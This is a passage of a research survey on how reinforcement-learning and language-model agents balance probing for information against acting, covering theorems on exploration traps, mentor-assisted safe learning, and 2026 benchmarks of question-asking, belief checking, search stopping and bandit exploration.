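- In the true environment, the agent can't get close to the maximum reward forever (the "No Heaven" assumption).

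Then, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. For a capable agent in the real world, losing that ability would mean losing most of its abilities.

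The proof shows that such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried some dangerous behaviour nine times and never tries it again. There is a computable environment that has looked exactly the same so far but gives maximum reward forever after the tenth attempt. In that environment the agent would remain far from optimal, which contradicts the first assumption. The same argument applies after any number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%.

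A second theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time. Its conclusion is weaker because opportunities for the event may continue, as long as they become rare enough.

An agent can fall into a trap and still be asymptotically optimal, because the criterion compares it only with the best policy from its current position. If every action in the trap gives zero reward, any action there is optimal.

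The danger comes largely from requiring an agent to do well in every computable environment. If its designers rule out worlds where deleting the database a tenth time brings endless reward, a repair agent has no reason to test that possibility, but its safety then depends on whether they ruled out the right worlds. Cohen and colleagues think a Bayes-optimal agent can reasonably decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, though how soon it does so depends on its prior.

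### Agents whose only goal is information

*Knowledge-seeking agents* are rewarded only for learning, so they don't have to balance probes against task actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two kinds. An *entropy-seeking* agent prefers observations that its model gives a low probability, while an *information-seeking* agent maximises expected information gain about which environment it is in. The two have the same goal in deterministic environments. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both are asymptotically optimal at this goal in all deterministic computable environments.

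Entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents respond differently to noise, as in the noisy TV example. In a grid simulation in *AIXIjs* (2017), the entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring to watch a square of random observations, while the information-seeking agent ignored it.

Even an information-seeking agent would be poor at repairs. Suppose it will see whether its repair worked. Once it has read the log and looked up the replica, it has only the exact cause left to learn, and either repair would reveal that equally well. It therefore has no reason to prefer the right repair.

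Some agents seek both knowledge and reward. BayesExp seeks information whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time, and otherwise pursues reward. This rule makes it asymptotically optimal on average over time, but also exposes it to the traps in Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

### Ways to avoid traps, and what they require

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result here, so every guarantee needs a further assumption.

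The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from any mistake, either because someone resets it periodically or because it can always return to every earlier state. The agent can then safely try everything. This assumption suits a simulator, but in a live service a rollback restores the configuration without undoing the hours of downtime. Some performance guarantees do without the assumption by measuring only how well the agent acts from its current state onward, so an agent that has trapped itself in a permanently bad state can still count as a success.

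Another approach is to let a mentor who knows the dangers do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that sometimes lets the mentor choose its action, with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. The rest of the time, it maximises expected reward. They prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs give some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy, and that these beliefs have finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn. It also assumes that the agent gives little weight to rewards in the very distant future.

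Mentee's test environment was a 10 × 10 grid where some squares were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor choose the action on about 7% of steps. However, the mentor makes only the exploratory steps safe, so Mentee could still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it generalised badly from what it had seen.

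Asking for help can also take up a lot of the mentor's time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless.

The 2025 algorithm by Plaut and colleagues asks for help when the current state is too far from any state in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering. This assumes that advice for one state works nearly as well in similar states. Over T steps, both the number of questions and the reward lost relative to the mentor grow roughly as

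T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. The share of steps with a question therefore falls towards zero, but very slowly when n is large. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps give about 32,000 questions for n = 1 and about 530,000 for n = 10. The agent also has to measure the distance between states perfectly and see the full state. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent with a hidden state, such as the one in the outage.

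A third approach limits exploration to steps the agent judges safe. Cohen and colleagues list methods that allow only actions from which the agent can probably return, or actions that probably lead to states like those it has already seen. Other methods give the agent a safe policy or a list of forbidden actions in advance. All of these methods depend on someone's knowledge of the dangers, and an agent with an overconfident model may judge a trap to be safe. The agent also can't learn anything that only a risky step would reveal.

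A strict ban on irreversible steps would prevent the outage agent from making either repair, so the limit has to apply only to probes. If the agent can read the log, ruling out the load test lowers its expected utility by 1.8, from 66.8 to 65. If there is no log, the same rule lowers it by 22.5, because the agent has to repair the configuration without evidence.

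## How language-model agents divide steps between probing and acting

Few language-model agents calculate an information gain or a value of information before each step. Most decide whether to probe or act based on the conversation so far, and developers influence the choice through prompts, added rules or further training. In experiments from 2026, agents often stopped probing too early, and many of their questions were about things that didn't matter. The models in these experiments vary widely in age and size, so a result for one may not hold for another.

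### Asking about the facts that matter

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask about facts that could change their plans. Their benchmark, *Ask2Decide*, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and a set of records that lack several facts about the day. An operator, either a person or a program, has these facts but answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals none of them. The operator sends at most 15 messages. The agent can use an optimisation solver and is told that its first plan will count.

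The researchers also used a solver to calculate how much each hidden fact matters. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. Any other plan has a loss equal to the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. The regret from not knowing a fact is then

minₓ max(loss of plan x if the fact holds, loss of plan x if it doesn't).

The regret is the worst-case loss of the safest plan, and it is 0 if one plan is best whether or not the fact is true. Unlike the value of information, it doesn't depend on how likely the fact is. A fact can make the outcome worse without changing the decision. In a task about blending sweets, an updated ingredient price lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the regret is 0.

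The regret of a hidden fact depends on what else the agent knows. In one task, the agent must find the shortest routes for two passenger vehicles. One hidden fact is that no ride may last longer than 25 minutes. For an agent that knows only the records, this fact has a regret of 0, because the same plan is best with or without the limit. Other hidden facts call for different routes. For example, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, not 11:40 as the records state. Once the agent knows all the other facts, the ride limit has a regret of 0.141, because keeping to it makes the shortest routes 14.1% longer. An agent that ignores the limit may submit a plan that nobody can carry out.

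The ride limit is therefore complementary to the other facts, like the second server's software version in the earlier example. An agent that valued each question separately, using only the records, would see no reason to ask about the limit. Vehicle 1's deadline shows the opposite pattern, with a regret of 0.353 by itself and only 0.007 once the agent knows the other facts.

To find out whether agents can tell useful facts from useless ones, Tang and colleagues gave many of the useful facts a "twin". This is a fact of the same form about another object, and it never changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 also has an early deadline, for instance, but the best plan already meets it. *Optimal Question Asking* had no such controls, since its agents only had to identify an item. The results for four models were:

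| Model | Questions per task | First plans that were infeasible | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts given | Useful facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

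When the models received every fact at the start, 5–28% of their plans were infeasible, compared with 58–98% when they had to ask for facts. Most of the failures therefore came from missing information rather than poor planning. The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the useful facts and 32–41% of their irrelevant twins, so they favored useful facts only slightly.

Some of the failures came from asking too few questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked an average of 1.3 questions on the easiest tasks, even though each had four hidden facts and the scoring didn't penalise questions. Its loss on these tasks was 0.53, compared with 0 when it had all the facts. But asking more questions wasn't enough on large tasks. In a group of 17 of them, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins.

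An agent could revise a rejected plan up to twice. These revisions reduced the loss to between 0.42 and 0.45 for three of the models and to 0.62 for GLM-5.3 Flash, which had asked almost nothing. A rejected plan works as a probe because the agent learns from the rejection that something is wrong, but in practice the first plan may already have done damage.

Simulated users can make this kind of trial and error look more effective than it is. In 79 sessions with 19 people as operators, 43% of the replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary language-model operator. Tang and colleagues therefore built a simulated operator that withheld the fact about as often as people did, and used it to compare the four models.

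They ran each model only once per task, so the small preference for useful facts is uncertain. The effect of missing information is much larger and appeared in all four models. Three of the four are Flash versions, which developers design for speed and low prices, so the strongest current models may do better. Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to rank questions by regret, much as Dong and colleagues' agents ranked them by value of information. An agent would first have to guess what the hidden facts might be.

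### Checking facts that may be out of date

In a long task, an agent may also rely on facts that were true earlier but no longer are. Song and Cai developed a method called *EnvProbe* for this problem and tested it with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. At each step, it gives every stored fact four scores between 0 and 1:

- how important the fact is to the task, compared with the most important fact;
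- how directly the next planned action depends on it;
- how many steps ago the agent last checked it, divided by 10 and capped at 1;
- how unsure the model says it is about the fact.

EnvProbe adds the four scores for each fact. If the highest total is above a threshold and the agent has probes left, the agent checks that fact. Otherwise, it carries out its planned action. Like AOI, EnvProbe uses a sum with fixed weights, but its sum has no term for progress, so the choice between probing and acting depends on the threshold.

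Song and Cai also derive a limit on the chance of success. Suppose an agent has H steps, uses P of them for probes and needs K effective task actions to succeed. If each action is effective with probability at most η, then

P(success) ≤ min(1, η(H − P)/K).

With 20 steps, eight required actions and η = 0.8, the upper bound on the chance of success is 1 for ten probes and 0.8 for twelve. The bound is loose, since it gives 0.6 for 14 probes even though an agent with six steps left can't complete eight actions. It also doesn't prove that probing lowers the chance of success, because better information can raise η.

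Song and Cai first tested the method on simulated tasks in which some tools had to run before others. With EnvProbe, 43.1% of the agent's stored facts were correct at the end, compared with 31.3% when it probed at regular intervals. They then removed parts of the score:

| Version of the score | Share of facts correct at the end |
|---|---|
| All four parts | 0.431 |
| Without importance | 0.271 |
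| Without dependence of the next action | 0.310 |
| Without time since the last check | 0.405 |
| Without stated uncertainty | 0.488 |
| Importance and dependence only | 0.491 |

Dropping the model's stated uncertainty made its beliefs more accurate. One weakness of stated uncertainty as a signal is that an agent that checks only the beliefs it is unsure about never finds errors in the ones it is confident about. If ten of its beliefs are wrong and it is confident about six of them, it can correct at most four.

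However, dropping stated uncertainty also cut task success from 20.5% to 8.2%. Song and Cai see this as a trade-off between repairing beliefs and finishing the task. Extra probing doesn't easily explain the drop, because removing part of the score can only lower it, so with the same threshold the agent would be less likely to probe in any given situation. The agent may instead have checked facts that were less useful for its next actions.

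The source of the accuracy gain is also unclear. By the paper's count, none of EnvProbe's probes in the tool tasks corrected a wrong belief, compared with 29% of random probes. Song and Cai attribute this to limitations of the program that scored the probes.

The evidence is weaker for spatial tasks, in which objects moved or routes changed independently of the agent. EnvProbe ended with 34.1% of facts correct, compared with 30.3% for probing at regular intervals. But an agent that never probed scored 38.7%, and one that checked the facts it was least sure about scored 35.2%. Even a policy that could see which facts were wrong, and checked those, scored only 36.4%. The comparisons may not use the same runs, since the policy of checking the least certain facts scores 35.2% in one and 30.3% in another. Still, the figures don't support the paper's general claim that probing gives more accurate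 beliefs than not probing.

One possible reason is that task actions also return feedback, so a probe may replace a step that would have updated several facts. An object can also move again after the agent has checked it. Better-targeted probes may help, because the version that used only importance and dependence beat all the baselines on spatial tasks in accuracy and task success.

### Stopping a search too early or too late

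Agents that answer questions by searching for documents also have to decide when they have enough evidence. In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, to make this decision. During training, a separate program rated each search by how new and how useful its results were. If several searches in a row added little, the program sent the model a message to stop searching. If the model tried to answer while its searches were still useful and it gave the correct answer a low score, the program sent a message to search once more. The researchers gradually withdrew these messages, so the finished models made the decision without them.

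Training with messages about when to stop led the 3B model to search less on Natural Questions, a set of mostly simple factual questions, where it averaged 1.6 searches, compared with 2.0 without the messages. It searched more on HotpotQA, where an answer combines several facts, and the average rose from 1.8 to 2.4. Across seven sets of questions, the model got 41.1% right, compared with 32.5% for an existing training method, Search-R1. Part of this gain came from other changes, such as showing the model short extracts first and full passages only when needed, since the model still averaged 38.0% without the messages.

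Xiong and colleagues then changed the stopping point:

| Questions | Model stops by itself | One extra search | Last search removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 53.3% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| HotpotQA | 40.2% | 38.1% | 29.4% |

Stopping one search too early lowered accuracy by five to nine times as much as searching once too often. This comparison somewhat overstates the general harm of stopping early, because many of the simpler questions took only one search, so stopping early meant not searching at all. It also leaves out the time and money spent on searching. The small loss from an extra search suggests that these models, unlike the ideal agent in Good's theorem, are sometimes misled by unhelpful results when they could already answer correctly.

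An agent can also probe too little because it thinks for too long. Yao and colleagues noticed that some of their agents used up their allowance of text on reasoning before they had gathered enough information. They added a penalty for failed episodes that ended early. If an episode could have T turns but ended after T′, each turn lost

λ(T − T′)/T′,

where λ here sets the size of the penalty. With 15 turns available, failing after five loses 2λ per turn, and failing after ten loses 0.5λ.

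### Exploration in bandits and games

Bandit problems test whether an agent keeps trying options it knows little about. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested language models on bandit problems in which each option gave a reward of 1 with an unknown probability, and found that most of the models explored poorly. *DORA Explorer* (2026) uses the same kind of problem to test a way of improving exploration in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B without further training.

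Results for models of this size may not apply to larger ones. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) dropped Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B from its main experiments because they explored too little. Qwen3 14B performed much like Qwen3 32B.

Other recent studies also found that agents commit too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose which of two other agents should do some work in each of 50 rounds. Language-model agents usually settled on one within the first few rounds and never reconsidered, and it was often the worse one. An upper confidence bound rule mostly chose the better agent and occasionally tried the other.

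*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on two bandit tasks, each with two options. In the first, both options gave a reward 25% of the time. In the second, the rates were 75% and 25%. The models explored too little in both. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made their choices look more varied but didn't change their underlying strategy.

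Models may also describe their choices as exploration when they learn little from them. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examined 13,484 written explanations from models that were choosing experiments. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of them, but choices with a more strongly stated intention to explore weren't more informative. Reasoning also made the models stay closer to what they had already tried. Developers therefore can't assume that a step an agent calls exploratory will be informative.

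In games with separate actions for looking and moving, models differ greatly in how much they probe. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), five models played a grid game in which they could scan, measure, move or interact with objects, and some gathered far more information early on than others. Trial and error was a poor strategy because the harm from hazards added up.

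*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) quizzed agents about environments in which they had worked. It attributes the gaps in their knowledge mainly to too little exploration and partly to memory failures. Agents explore too little because developers usually optimise them to finish a task in few steps. These gaps matter only if a later task depends on the missing facts.

### Adding a rule for exploration

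The simplest way to keep an agent from acting before it has looked around is to set aside some steps for exploration. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), an agent first explores for a fixed number of steps without knowing its task. It then summarises what it has learned and receives the summary along with the task. But because the agent doesn't know its goal while exploring, it can't tell which logs or replicas will be relevant.

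*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives the agent an estimate of its own confidence or of the state of its environment, so that it can decide whether another check is worthwhile. Language-model agents failed to make this decision optimally even in simple settings, whether prompted or trained by reinforcement learning.

Bae and colleagues measured what their information-gain rule added when an agent searched simulated homes for objects:

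| Method of choosing where to look | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random unexplored place | 74.6% | 19.8 |
| Most likely place, with updated beliefs | 82.4% | 11.7 |
| Tree search without information gain | 85.0% | 14.7 |
| Highest expected information gain | 87.4% | 13.8 |

Compared with going to the most likely place, the rule found the object more often but took about two more steps. It also helped a weaker model more than it helped GPT-4. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the agent succeeded in 76.0% of tasks, compared with 60.5% for the best alternative. With GPT-4, it succeeded in 90.0%, while a method that prompts the model to compare its situation with its goal reached 93.3%. As in Peterson and Verstynen's bandit tasks, the agent had little irrelevant information to distract it.

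Liu and colleagues point out that a value-of-information rule can rank only the steps that the agent's interface offers. The same is true of any other selection rule, so an agent that can search for documents but can't run an experiment will never choose the experiment, however accurate its estimates are.

### Training agents to seek information

Training on successful examples can teach an agent a fixed routine. Bae and colleagues trained a model on expert searches and tested it in homes with similar rooms but different object locations. In 84.5% of its searches, it visited rooms in an order it had seen during training. Developers can instead reward an agent for the information it gains, but this helps only if the agent learns facts relevant to the task and uses them.

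Some information is always necessary. Suppose a user has one of M equally likely intentions. To identify the right one with an error rate of at most δ, an agent has to gain at least

ln M − h(δ) − δ ln(M − 1)

nats about it, where h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ. For eight intentions and a 10% error rate, this is 1.56 nats, or 2.25 bits. *InfoPO* (2026) uses a minimum of this kind to justify rewarding a model for how much each reply changes its next action. An irrelevant answer then earns nothing if the agent ignores it. However, such a reward can also miss useful answers. In the earlier example of the machine with the inverted display, a digit is necessary for the repair but needn't change which digit the agent reads next.

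In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small Google model, Gemma-4-E4B, for expected information gain in Twenty Questions. The model reasoned before each question, and GPT-5 estimated how likely each reply was for each of 200 animals. After training on animals, the model solved more games than the untrained version in that category and in plants, celebrities and countries. Without this training, reasoning lowered the success rate in all four categories.

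The trained model took 39 seconds per game, compared with 2,376 seconds for the method of Choudhury and colleagues, which calculates information gain during the game. With Gemma, that method improved only modestly on the untrained model with reasoning, and in some categories it did worse than the untrained model without reasoning. The small model's probabilities may have been too inaccurate for the calculation to help.

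The quality of the reward also depended on its list of possible answers. Kriz and colleagues trained another version with only mammals on the list, so the question "Is it a mammal?" earned almost no reward. This version was significantly worse than the untrained model at identifying other animals.

The researchers then tested whether the skill would transfer to medical questions. After training on a version of Twenty Questions about diseases, Gemma asked five questions in each of 187 simulated patient cases, and GPT-5 chose a diagnosis from the conversation. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% for skin conditions that weren't in the training set, and from 84.8% to 90.2% for other specialties. The gains were only four and five additional correct cases, respectively, with standard errors between 2.3 and 3.8 percentage points. Gemma's questions may have become more useful, but the test didn't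 measure whether Gemma could use the answers, since GPT-5 made the diagnoses.

Kriz and colleagues also trained some models with a reward for information gained over two steps. In one medical task, the first question revealed nothing useful by itself but made the next one informative. The model trained with the two-step reward learned to ask that first question, and it identified the disease much more often than the model trained with a one-step reward. Training can therefore teach an agent to combine probes that would score poorly on one-step information gain. The two-step reward helped less in ordinary Twenty Questions.

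Learning to ask good questions doesn't necessarily teach a model to use the answers. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama-3.1 8B to imitate a program that kept an explicit belief and always asked the question with the highest expected information gain. Some copies learned only the program's actions, while others also learned to write down its belief at each turn:

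| Task | Untrained model | Actions only | Actions and beliefs | Teacher program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits fully identified | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Average attempts to guess a word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Imitating the actions was enough in the circuit task because the replies directly revealed most of the answer. To recommend a film, the model had to infer a person's tastes from ten comparisons and apply them to 40 new films. When Li and colleagues gave the actions-only model the teacher's questions and replies, its recommendations hardly improved. When they instead used an ideal calculation to choose films based on the model's own questions and replies, it recovered much of the teacher's success. The model had gathered useful information but couldn't use it to choose well. Tang and colleagues cite a similar finding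 from a cooperative version of Battleship, where highly informative questions did not by themselves improve play.

The skill also failed to transfer between the three tasks. Li and colleagues trained models on two tasks at a time and tested them on the third. The models solved the tasks they had practised but did no better than the untrained model on the new one, and in one case did worse. Kriz and colleagues did find some transfer. This may have been because they tested a much smaller change, from guessing diseases to questioning patients, or because they trained the model's reasoning as well as its questions.
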